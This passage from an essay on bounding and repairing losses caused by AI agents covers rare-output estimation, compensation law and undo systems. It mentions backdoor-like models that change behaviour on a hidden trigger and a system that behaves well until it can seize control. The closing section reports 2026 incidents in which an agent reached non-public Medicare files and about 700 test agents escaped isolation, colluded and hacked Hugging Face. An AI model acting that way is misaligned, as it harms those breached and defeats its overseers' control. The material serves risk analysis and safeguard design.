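
Every calculation so far takes the size and probability of losses as known. A developer who claims that ρ is $10 has an argument for that number, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters for very small probabilities. If X is a catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

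P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

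One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance that the report is wrong. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that 0.1 to 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite hospital studies that imply dose errors in 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, even though lives depend on getting the dose right.

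They divide the possible mistakes into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. For the bill-paying agent, the theory might wrongly assume that banks always reverse fraudulent transfers. The model might leave out the agent's ability to arrange an overdraft. In the calculation, someone might have entered a limit in cents as if it were in dollars.

Ord and his co-authors accept that, in general, uncertainty can make a risk smaller as well as larger, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. A limit on losses has a similar asymmetry, because the developer is safe if the true ρ is below $10 but not if it is above.

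Because Christiano defined ρ in terms of expected utility, doubts about ρ also raise it. Suppose the developer's argument that no payment can lose more than $10 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, in which case one kind of payment would lose $1 million. By the developer's own expectations, that payment costs up to

0.999 × $10 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 ≈ $1,010

so ρ is about $1,010. To keep ρ near $10, the developer would have to be almost certain of the argument or limit how much the payment could cost if the argument failed.

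Averaging over many decisions doesn't remove this risk, because the argument is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them. Suppose the figures in the report example apply to each decision, so the risk per decision is about one in a million. Over a million decisions, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.2 per cent, instead of the 63 per cent it would be if the risks were independent. Half of the 0.2 per cent comes from the one-in-a-billion risk adding up, and half from the chance that the argument is flawed, in which case a catastrophe is practically certain.

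A second, equally reliable argument would cut the chance that both are flawed to one in a million, but only if the two are independent. Two safety arguments for the same agent may both be flawed for the same reason, like the ten hypothetical studies that shared a theory.

According to Weitzman, people can't learn the probabilities of extreme disasters accurately enough from experience alone, and uncertainty about a distribution makes its tail fatter. For example, if losses follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, and an engineer knows its mean and standard deviation, the chance that the next loss is more than five standard deviations above the mean is 1 in 3.5 million. If the engineer has to estimate both quantities from five past losses, the chance that the next one is more than five estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean is about 1 in 200, so the engineer has to plan as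 if the tail were fat.

Weitzman was writing about climate change, where the damage has no prior limit. By his definition, any loss with a fixed maximum has a thin tail. If the firm keeps only $500 in the account the agent can use, and the bank allows no overdraft, nobody needs to estimate the chance of a $1 million theft from it.

### Measuring rare outputs

The probabilities of rare model outputs are easier to study than those of rare events in the world, because researchers can run a model many times. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models that had received safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always gave its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests. A test that samples one answer per request would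 miss most of this risk.

Such large samples take a lot of compute, so several groups use importance sampling. They build an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, sample from it and then correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million samples, and each harmful answer is 10,000 times as likely in the altered model. The altered model then gives a harmful answer once in a hundred samples, so a thousand samples contain about ten. Counting each as one ten-thousandth of an answer gives a total of 0.001 per thousand samples, which is the correct rate of one in a million.

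Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity by adding a direction associated with harmful answers. They matched brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found harmless-looking changes in the wording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one request is weak evidence about similar ones.

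Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied even rarer events. Their method adjusts the model's weights to make the event more likely, and needs no initial examples of it. They tested events as rare as one in a billion on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights, much smaller than the leading systems. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the rarest events.

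The estimates were still rough. On the smaller model, for events rarer than one in 10 million, 95 per cent of estimates fell within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, or a factor of about 16. If the estimate is one in 100 million, the chance of the event in a million decisions could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 15 per cent. That range is useful, but it may not be enough to decide whether to deploy the model.

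Importance sampling also requires the altered model to produce the same kinds of bad output as the original. If it misses one kind, the estimate will usually be too low. Wu and Hilton, who searched for unusual inputs instead of unusual outputs, noted that their version is at least as hard as finding an example of the bad behaviour. A model that misbehaves only in response to a secret cue could therefore go undetected.

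They therefore also tried to extrapolate from the model's internal activity, by fitting a distribution to the values inside the model on ordinary inputs and calculating how much of that distribution would produce the rare output. In tests on models with one to four layers and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, extrapolation did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. The Alignment Research Center, where both worked, remains interested in methods that don't need to find a bad input. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing it on ordinary inputs in 2025 would not reveal that its behavior will change, but examining its internal workings might.

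Outsiders can't see the internal activity of commercial models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only prompts and answers. They break a rare event into steps, such as the chance that an answer is long and the chance that a long answer is very long, and multiply the probabilities. Three steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a thousand, and every step is common enough to measure. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessively long answers. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the researchers say the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

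To predict real use, developers need to know what people will ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a sample of queries to forecast how the risk grows as a model answers more of them. This works best if future queries resemble past ones. Distribution shift breaks that assumption, and online training was supposed to make it unnecessary.

These methods estimate how often a model produces a kind of output that someone has to specify in advance, not how much harm that output causes. A model may be equally likely to output an instruction to empty an account whether the account holds $500 or $5 million, but the second loss is 10,000 times as large.

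## Compensation for harm that cannot be undone

If a payments agent sends the $500 in a customer's account to a thief who disappears, nobody can get that money back. The firm that runs the agent can still give the customer another $500 and bear the loss itself. If compensation like this were good enough, people could accept some permanent harm, and a rule against irreversible actions would be stricter than it needs to be.

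### Undoing, paying and offsetting

Suppose a clinic's office assistant shares patients' records with a scheduling company to shorten waiting times. A thousand patients each save $30 because they miss less work. One patient's employer learns about her illness from the records and fires her, and she loses $20,000 in wages.

Undoing the harm would mean making the employer forget what he read. Compensating her would mean paying her $20,000, and probably more for her lost privacy. If the clinic did neither and pointed out that its patients as a group are $10,000 better off, it would be offsetting, which sets gains to some people against losses to others. Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, also separates compensation from restitution, which returns the lost thing. A cyclist gets restitution if the police return her stolen bicycle, and compensation if an insurer buys her a new one.

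Christiano's regret total lets gains offset harms, because the utility in his definition is a single number for how good the whole future is. If that number is a sum of dollars, sharing the records raises it by $10,000. A system aligned with that sum would share them, so the clinic assistant's regret is zero, while the regret of an assistant that protected the patient would be $10,000.

A gain from one decision can also cancel a loss from another. If the assistant costs one patient $500 in March and in June finds another patient a $500 discount that an aligned system would have missed, the two decisions together add nothing to its regret.

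Compensation barely changes the total loss. If the clinic pays the dismissed patient $20,000, she gains exactly what the clinic loses. Processing the payment might cost another $50, so by this measure paying her is slightly worse than paying her nothing.

A developer could give large individual losses more weight. Zeckhauser (1996), in *The Economics of Catastrophes*, notes that $1 billion of damage would cause much misery if 100,000 people lost $10,000 each, but would matter little if every American lost $4. If the patient's $20,000 loss counted double, sharing the records would be a net loss of $10,000. But if 2,000 patients saved $30 each, their gains would again outweigh her loss, and she would still receive nothing.

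### Payments that winners could make

In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that help some people and hurt others. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. Sharing the records passes this test if the dismissed woman loses only the $20,000 in wages, because each of the thousand patients could give her $20 and keep $10.

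Defenders of the test can reply that it measures only whether a change creates more value than it destroys, and that governments can deal with distribution separately through taxes and benefits. They can also argue that nearly everyone gains overall from many such changes. This second argument is reasonable for small losses that fall on different people each time, but it fails if the same people keep losing, as patients with illnesses that employers dislike probably would whenever clinics shared records more freely.

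Goodin observes that if the winners could compensate the losers and don't, someone has decided to leave the losers uncompensated. That decision needs its own justification, and the fact that compensation was possible doesn't provide one.

### What a payment would have to achieve

Compensation that is actually paid is a more plausible substitute for reversibility. If a victim ends up as well off as she would otherwise have been, she seems to have no complaint, even if nobody can undo the act. Robert Nozick defines full compensation in much the same way in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). This works only if someone identifies the victim, something can adequately make up for what she lost, and the payer has the money and hands it over.

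A double charge is easy to compensate. Suppose a shop's billing agent charges a customer $80 twice, and her bank adds a $35 overdraft fee. The shop can identify her from its records. She lost only money, so $115 restores her position, and the shop can afford it. If it refuses to refund the duplicate charge, she can usually dispute it with her card company.

The leaked medical record is harder to compensate for. The clinic knows whose record it was, but if an employer reads it and rejects the patient's job application, neither she nor the clinic may ever find out why. If the leak clearly caused the rejection, the clinic can replace her lost wages. Nozick tentatively counts only what a reasonably prudent victim would lose, so if she could find similar work in three months, the clinic would owe her three months' pay. The payment would not undo the disclosure, because the forty strangers who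 saw her record would still know her diagnosis.

Goodin distinguishes compensation that gives people new means to their old aims from compensation that offers them different aims. An artificial leg helps someone who has lost a leg to keep walking. A Mediterranean cruise might leave a bereaved man as content as he was before, but it gives him nothing like what he lost. Three months' pay lets the patient live as she had planned, while money for her lost privacy can only buy her something else.

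Economists often treat these payments as equivalent if they leave the person equally satisfied. Goodin objects that forcing people to swap their own aims for others interferes with their lives, however good the bargain. Someone who sells a house without the owner's permission can't excuse himself by showing that he got an excellent price. When planners of a third London airport asked residents what sum would compensate them for moving away, 8 per cent said they wouldn't move at any price. Goodin concludes only that offering these residents money doesn't address their complaint, not that the airport mustn't be built. In *The Irreplaceability of Place*, Madock (2021) uses Goodin's theory to ask whether compensation itself fails people who lose their homeland.

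Money may also fail to repair the moral harm of an injury. Hayenhjelm, in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, describes the dominant view that compensation can't fully repair a moral harm without punishment or an apology. She distinguishes payments that express regret from payments that only cover a loss. If the clinic's software automatically sent the patient a cheque, she might reasonably think nobody had apologised to her.

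A death fails the test outright, because the victim can't receive anything. Her family can, but Zeckhauser argues that losing a child doesn't make money more useful to the parents and may make it less so, so a rational parent wouldn't insure against the loss. He would stop courts from awarding damages for wrongful death and have people carry their own insurance. This would make compensation cheaper, but it would also give those who now pay damages one less reason to prevent deaths. Goodin cites an opposing principle from injury law, that killing someone shouldn't cost less than maiming her.

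Nozick suggests a partial solution, in which living people sell the right to any payment due on their death. If a delivery drone has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a particular resident, and her estate would then receive $5 million, she could sell that right for up to $5. She can spend the money, but it compensates her for the risk and not for her death.

A payment that is right after a death can be the wrong basis for deciding how much to spend on preventing one. In Goodin's example, a government pays £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by snipers. He thinks that paying this sum does not justify using it to decide whether to buy flak jackets.

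### Why payment isn't permission

Nozick argues that even full compensation wouldn't justify allowing every harm, partly because people would fear some harms in advance. A man who hears that someone collected $2,000 for a broken arm may think it a good bargain. If a stranger then tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will probably spend the month jumping at noises. Everyone who might be a victim shares this fear, but only the actual victims get paid. Some losses don't frighten people this way. Nozick wouldn't spend a month dreading the loss of his car if whoever might take it would pay for all the inconvenience. A double charge seems similar to the car. Leaks of medical information seem different, because people who expect them may stop telling their doctors things.

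Another reason is fairness. Nozick objects that a system which allows people to act without consent whenever they fully compensate the victim gives them all the benefit of the exchange, which he calls unfair and arbitrary. Suppose a developer takes a photographer's private pictures without asking, trains a model on them and gains $50,000. If the least she would have accepted is $1,000, full compensation requires only that amount, and the developer keeps the other $49,000. If it had asked first, she could have bargained for more.

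Compensation is also a weak deterrent when victims don't always notice the harm. Suppose a billing agent overcharges people by $80, one in five of them complains, and each complaint costs the firm $100 for the refund and the paperwork. By Nozick's comparison, the firm expects to lose $20 on each overcharge (0.2 × $100) and to gain $64 (0.8 × $80), so it profits from the mistake unless it also faces a penalty. Compensation also deters poorly when each person's loss is small, even if everyone notices. If a company costs every person in the United States 20 cents, about $68 million in all, nobody has a good enough reason to sue alone. Nozick suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole group.

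Most decisions by an AI system impose only a chance of harm. For such risks, Nozick considers banning the act, compensating the people it harms, and compensating everyone it puts at risk. He thinks the last is fairer but would be enormously expensive to administer, and he doesn't find a precise rule for choosing. He adds that people who forbid someone an important everyday activity for their own safety, such as driving for a man with epilepsy, may owe him compensation. He doesn't extend this to a manufacturer with an unusually dangerous process, and an AI developer is probably more like that manufacturer than like the driver. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called Nozick's account of when people may forcibly prevent risky acts "radically mistaken".

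### Irreparable harm in law

When someone asks a court to stop an act before it happens, the court has to decide whether payment afterwards would be enough. Courts ordinarily let people act and award damages later. Before issuing a permanent injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it), a US court usually has to find that the harm is irreparable and that money damages would be inadequate. The Supreme Court restated this test in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), along with requirements to weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest.

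In this test, "irreparable" means something closer to "impossible to compensate" than to "permanent". If a builder is about to flatten a neighbour's garden shed by mistake, the harm is reparable even though the shed will be gone for good, because damages will pay for another. Publishing a patient's record would be irreparable even if it stayed online for only a day, since damages won't restore her privacy. Goodin explains that courts step in early when the interests at stake are so unlike anything people buy and sell that a money value would mean little. Some US courts have also found harm irreparable because the defendant would probably be insolvent before it could pay.

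Developers could ask the same question about an AI system's actions, but they couldn't rely on a court to answer it. A judge can stop an act only if someone anticipates it, and an AI office assistant can email forty strangers in a second. Developers would have to decide in advance which actions the assistant may take without a person's approval.

### Harm larger than the payer

A firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, but only up to the value of the firm. Suppose an AI developer worth $1 billion runs a system that has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. The developer can't lose more than $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $100,000 a year. If a safeguard costing $2 million a year would remove the risk, society would gain $8 million a year, but the developer would be $1.9 million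 a year worse off.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The judgment proof problem* (1986). Someone is judgment-proof if he doesn't have enough money to pay what a court orders. He also has little reason to buy insurance. In one of Shavell's examples, a person could cause $100,000 of harm but would have to pay only $30,000 of it. If he insured the full amount, 70% of his premium would cover the $70,000 he would never have paid.

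Large companies can exploit this by handing dangerous work to small ones. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Zeckhauser wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to find small firms shipping oil for the major companies. An AI company could likewise put its riskiest agent in a subsidiary with few assets.

Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, showed that some risk-averse people who could not pay in full for the harm they might cause spend more on care than people who could. A founder who dreads losing her company may therefore be more careful than the calculation suggests. But she can lose the company only once, so she would lose no more from $100 billion of damage than from $2 billion.

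One remedy is to require anyone doing something dangerous to have enough assets or insurance to cover the harm it could cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that such rules can improve decisions about whether to take a risk and how much care to use. They can also exclude people whose activities are worthwhile but who have too little money to meet the requirement. Compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, but less careful if it can't. An insurer that couldn't tell how well a developer had tested its model would have to charge careful and careless developers the same premium.

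### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of uninsurable catastrophes before they happen. These are catastrophes that would cause more damage than any developer or insurer could pay for, or would leave no court to order payment. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been such a catastrophe, Weil would have courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's own loss.

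Suppose the fault behind the $100 billion risk also has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 million accident. The disaster would leave $99 billion unpaid and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected shortfall is $9.9 million a year. The smaller accident happens once in a hundred years on average, so a court would have to add $990 million to the damages for each one to recover that shortfall. The developer's expected payments would then rise to about $10 million a year, making the $2 million safeguard worth buying.

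The example works only because the accident is a hundred times as likely as the disaster. If it were ten times as likely, the award would have to be $9.9 billion, and the developer again could not pay. If the fault never caused a smaller accident, there would be nothing to charge for. This could happen with a system that behaves well until it can seize control.

US law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that his proposal would require a change in the law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 990 times that compensation. A court would also need a reliable estimate of the 1-in-10,000 chance, which experience can't supply. Zeckhauser points out that charging firms too much leads them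 to take excessive precautions, and that public anger after a disaster makes an accurate award less likely.

Punitive damages have a separate justification when victims can't get full compensation. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2013), in *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria*, studied accidents that either the injurer or the victim could prevent. For example, a clinic can protect its records, or patients who don't trust it can withhold sensitive details. If patients withhold details, the clinic has less reason to improve its security, even if that would be the cheaper solution. In their model, punitive damages make such inefficient outcomes less likely over time but don't rule them out.

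### What insurers are willing to cover

Compulsory insurance can work only if insurers are willing to sell it. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from the policies they sell to businesses. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion covered any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusion. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available.

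Insurers worried less about a single large claim than about many claims arising from the same fault. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could cope with a $400 million loss at one company, but not with an AI supplier's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, there is about a 1 per cent chance that they exceed $125 million. If all the businesses use the same model, and it fails either for all of them or for none, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the insurer owes $10 billion. The expected cost is the same, but premiums that would cover the independent claims would fall far short of covering a shared failure.

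Zeckhauser attributes some of the financial trouble at Lloyd's of London, a market where insurers share large risks, to its failure to foresee a surge in lawsuits that affected many policies at once. He adds that insurers know much more about accidents that happen dozens of times a year than about those that happen once a century. Insurers could cap what they pay, but then they wouldn't protect anyone from extreme losses.

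Not every insurer retreated. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such cover could pay for a chatbot's wrong refund, but a policy with an ordinary limit would cover very little of a $100 billion loss.

### When payment is enough

Compensation would let the household robot work in the kitchen, which a ban on irreversible actions prevents because a broken cup can't be restored. The robot's maker could agree with the household on a price for each ordinary cup and set aside $50 before the robot starts work. The agreement also deals with Nozick's worries about fear and fairness, because the household chose the risk and the price. The owner can exclude her grandmother's cup from the agreement and tell the robot not to touch it.

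Compensation could cover many permanent mistakes involving money and replaceable goods, provided that the firm records who lost what and keeps the compensation money where it would be safe if the firm failed. It is much less suitable for harm to strangers who never agreed to the arrangement, and it can't make a death or a lost reputation acceptable. A loss bound is still needed because someone has to pay for every loss.

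Prompt payment could hide a fault, because customers who get their money back quickly may not complain, and developers find some of the mistakes they train on through complaints. Developers therefore have to treat each refund as evidence of an error.

Compensation also requires courts, banks and payers to survive the harm, so it offers no protection against an AI takeover. In the early 1960s, Zeckhauser worked for an insurance company whose staff understood that its policies would pay nothing after a major war, because its assets would be gone, but the company decided not to mention this in its contracts.

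## Undo and damage limits in deployed AI agents

A firm that uses AI agents pays less compensation if the agents can undo their mistakes, or if it never gives them the means to make expensive ones. Engineers have built software for both purposes, mostly for agents that run on a language model and act through tools (programs and online services such as email or a database).

### An early design

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge an agent's results than to check its plans in advance, especially when the plan is code. But checking afterwards is only safe if people can reverse a bad result or know that it can't be very bad. GoEX, a program that carries out an agent's actions, therefore lets people undo actions where possible and limits the potential harm from those that can't be undone, which the researchers call damage confinement.

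To undo an action, GoEX looks in a table for the action that reverses it. If the table has no entry, GoEX has the language model write one and records whether it worked. The model can therefore get each new reversal wrong once. That may be acceptable for a chat message but not for a company's only customer database, so developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves. Even simple reversals need care, because deleting messages reverses sending one only if the agent deletes the right number.

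GoEX offers two ways to undo a change to a database. The model can write a reverse operation, which GoEX first tests on a small mock database, or the database can leave the change unfinished until the user confirms it. The second is guaranteed to work but is slower, partly because other users may have to wait. For files, GoEX uses Git, a program that stores earlier versions, and confines the agent to one folder.

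An email can be unsent only for a short time, so for actions like this GoEX limits what the agent can access. A user might let it read emails but not send them, or accept the risk of it sending a pizza to the wrong address but not give it access to their bank account. The prototype did this crudely, by looking for the name of a service in the user's request and giving the agent access only to that service. Patil and colleagues described the design but didn't report tests of how well it worked.

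### Holding actions back until a task is finished

Undo is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's decisions. Even fewer could reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Undo is difficult partly because developers have to prepare for it before the agent acts. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that deleting a database, for example, destroys the information needed to recreate it. Each CoAgent tool therefore saves what it would need for a reversal before it changes anything. Payments and emails to outsiders can't be reversed, so the system delays them until agents earlier in the queue have finished.

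*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole task by treating it as a transaction, a group of steps that a system either completes or cancels together. In the paper's example, an agent investigates why a service has failed. It reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, writes a note on how to fix the fault and prepares a message for the engineers' chat. Every step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key.

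Cordon lets the agent edit a temporary copy of the files and holds the message in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each step used. At the end, it checks the edits and the message together against a set of rules, such as a ban on sending anything derived from a secret. If the task passes, Cordon copies the edits to the real files and sends the message; otherwise it discards both.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each included a harmful action. An unprotected agent took the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing ones stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26, whereas Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers wrote the tasks themselves, around harms that become visible only across several steps, which they had designed Cordon to catch. Even for similar tasks, 45 successes out of 45 show only that Cordon misses fewer than about 6 per cent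 of harmful actions, with 95 per cent confidence.

Waiting for approvals under Cordon raised the average time per task from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, an increase of 23 per cent. When Cordon rejected risky tasks automatically, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because those tasks ended early. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Cordon's rollback also worked in all 15 trials, in about four milliseconds, and the agent could carry on each time. Git's ordinary restore command typically left 73 differences in the files, and the agent couldn't carry on in any of the trials. A more thorough clean-up with Git worked in 12 trials. It failed in the other three because Git hadn't restored the files' access permissions, which many people wouldn't think to check.

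This rollback covers only the temporary copy. Cordon can't take back a message it has sent, but it keeps a record so that people can deal with the consequences. It also can't protect against tools whose effects it can't observe.

### Refundable, refundable for a fee, or final

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by how fully an agent can reverse them. In its example, an agent booking a holiday can cancel the flight for free and the hotel for a fee, but it can't recall the confirmation email once it's sent. Atomix therefore makes the reservations immediately and holds the email until every booking has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, Atomix deletes the unsent email and cancels the hotel, leaving the cancellation fee as a small, lasting loss.

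In 500 trials where something went wrong and the system should have cancelled an email, Atomix sent none of the emails. A system that acts first and reverses its actions later sent 400, and one that restarts from a saved checkpoint sent 200. But when the email was mislabelled so that Atomix no longer treated it as irreversible, Atomix sent 300. Its protection therefore depends on developers labelling every tool correctly, which takes about 17 lines of code per tool. Two older methods also stopped all 500 emails, but needed 30 and 50 lines.

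Atomix stood out less in recovering from faults, where it did about as well as restarting from a checkpoint. In the test, an agent running GPT-4.1 worked on 30 customer-service tasks while its tool calls failed at random 30 per cent of the time. The agent completed 17 tasks without leaving unwanted effects behind when it used Atomix, 16 when it restarted from a checkpoint, and at most two with any other method.

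A larger limitation is that Atomix doesn't evaluate what an email contains. If the clinic's assistant attached a patient's record to a message for forty strangers and every step ran without an error, Atomix would send it. Cordon might stop the message if someone had marked the record as confidential and set a rule about who could receive it. Delaying an action gives people time to check it, but they still have to know what would make it harmful.

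### Not knowing whether an action happened

An agent can also fail to undo a mistake because it doesn't know it has made one. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and tries again, so the customer pays twice.

In one study, researchers gave 12 office and computing tasks to two small language models, running each task both normally and with the confirmation of an action lost. The agents completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7 per cent of the cases where they had succeeded normally. Agents that simply tried again repeated the action in 53.3 per cent of trials. Commercial models showed a similar gap between normal performance and recovery.

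A standard remedy is to attach a unique code to each request so that the service can detect and ignore repeats. On the three tasks where the service supported such codes, the agents always recovered and never duplicated anything. But most of the other services ignored the codes, so the overall duplicate rate fell only to 45.4 per cent. Keeping a log on the agent's side barely helped, because it records only the agent's requests, not what the service did.

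A developer alone therefore can't make every action reversible. The company at the other end has to recognise repeats or accept cancellations. Somebody also has to notice the extra $1,200 before it can be refunded.

### Limits that undo nothing

Spending caps, narrow permissions and rate limits restrict how much damage an agent can do, but they don't undo it. For example, a payments agent whose account holds $500 and has no overdraft can lose only that $500. The firm has to apply such a cap to all copies of an agent together, since a hundred copies with $500 each could lose $50,000 through the same mistake.

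A rate limit restricts how fast losses build up, so the total depends on how long people take to notice. Suppose the clinic lets its assistant email at most five outsiders an hour. Leaking a record to forty outsiders would then take eight hours. If a receptionist spotted the mistake and stopped the assistant within the first hour, at most five of them would have received the record.

These limits restrict only what they measure, so an agent with a $10 spending cap could still delete a customer database without spending anything. Read-only access would prevent that, but reading can also be harmful. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies reading a file or fetching a web page as an action that never needs rolling back, because it doesn't change the outside world. Reading doesn't change the file, but a patient is harmed when the wrong person reads their record.

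Tight limits also make an agent less useful. Patil and colleagues pointed out that an agent with no passwords would be safe but couldn't do much.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many actions these systems would have to hold back. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through its public service in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single request to use a tool, such as running code or sending a message. Claude, Anthropic's own model, judged each call from its context. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

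The researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data because of customer privacy, though they checked the method on internal data where possible. They also couldn't always tell real actions from tests or see what happened before and after each call. That context matters because in the chemical plant example, disabling each of the first ninety-nine safeguards would count as a reversible action. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to undo, so the share of irreversible actions could rise as agents take on other kinds of work.

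Even an exact share of irreversible actions would not measure the size of the losses. In a million actions, 0.8 per cent is 8,000. If these are all thank-you notes with an expected loss of a cent each, the total expected loss is $80. If one of the 8,000 actions instead sends $1 million to a stranger, that action alone loses $1 million, but the share is the same. The other 992,000 could include the hospital shutdown, which was reversible but cost $2 million.

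Anthropic scored risk separately, on a scale from 1 (no consequences if the action went wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, one of the higher scores, although it only involves reading. The 0.8 per cent figure does not reflect these scores.

The study also found that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. This is closer to the kind of checking that Patil and colleagues recommended. It suits code, which people can usually change back, but interrupting an agent can't undo an email it has already sent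 to a customer.

### Two breaches in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI show how long a mistake can go uncorrected and how many agents can make it at once. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics site run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and the agency's staff first saw the message about 36 hours later.

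OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and criticised the company's delay in reporting it. His government set up a taskforce to review the breach.

Up to 54 days passed between the breach and its discovery. With a five-hour update cycle like Cursor's, OpenAI could have released 259 new versions in that time, but it could not have trained any of them on a mistake nobody had found. The retraining delay, k, therefore depended more on detection than on training speed. A single agent making one decision every three minutes would make about 26,000 decisions in 54 days. With a ρ of $10 and a million total decisions, a k of 26,000 raises the tighter regret bound from $10,000 to about $1.6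 million. If other copies could make the same mistake, k would be larger.

From what OpenAI has reported, the lasting loss was probably small, so correctability is the condition that clearly failed. The agent also got past the limits on its access, so the size of the loss depended on what the server contained and what the agent opened, rather than on a bound OpenAI had set.

The second breach happened faster and involved many more agents. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, OpenAI disclosed in late July that many of its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to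 contain them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had taken part in it. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

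OpenAI took seven to nine days to connect the attack with its agents, compared with 54 days in the Medicare case. But 700 agents, each making one decision every three minutes, make 14,000 decisions an hour. In less than two hours, they would make as many as the single Medicare agent could in 54 days. If each decision could lose $10, the agents could lose up to $6.7 million in two days.

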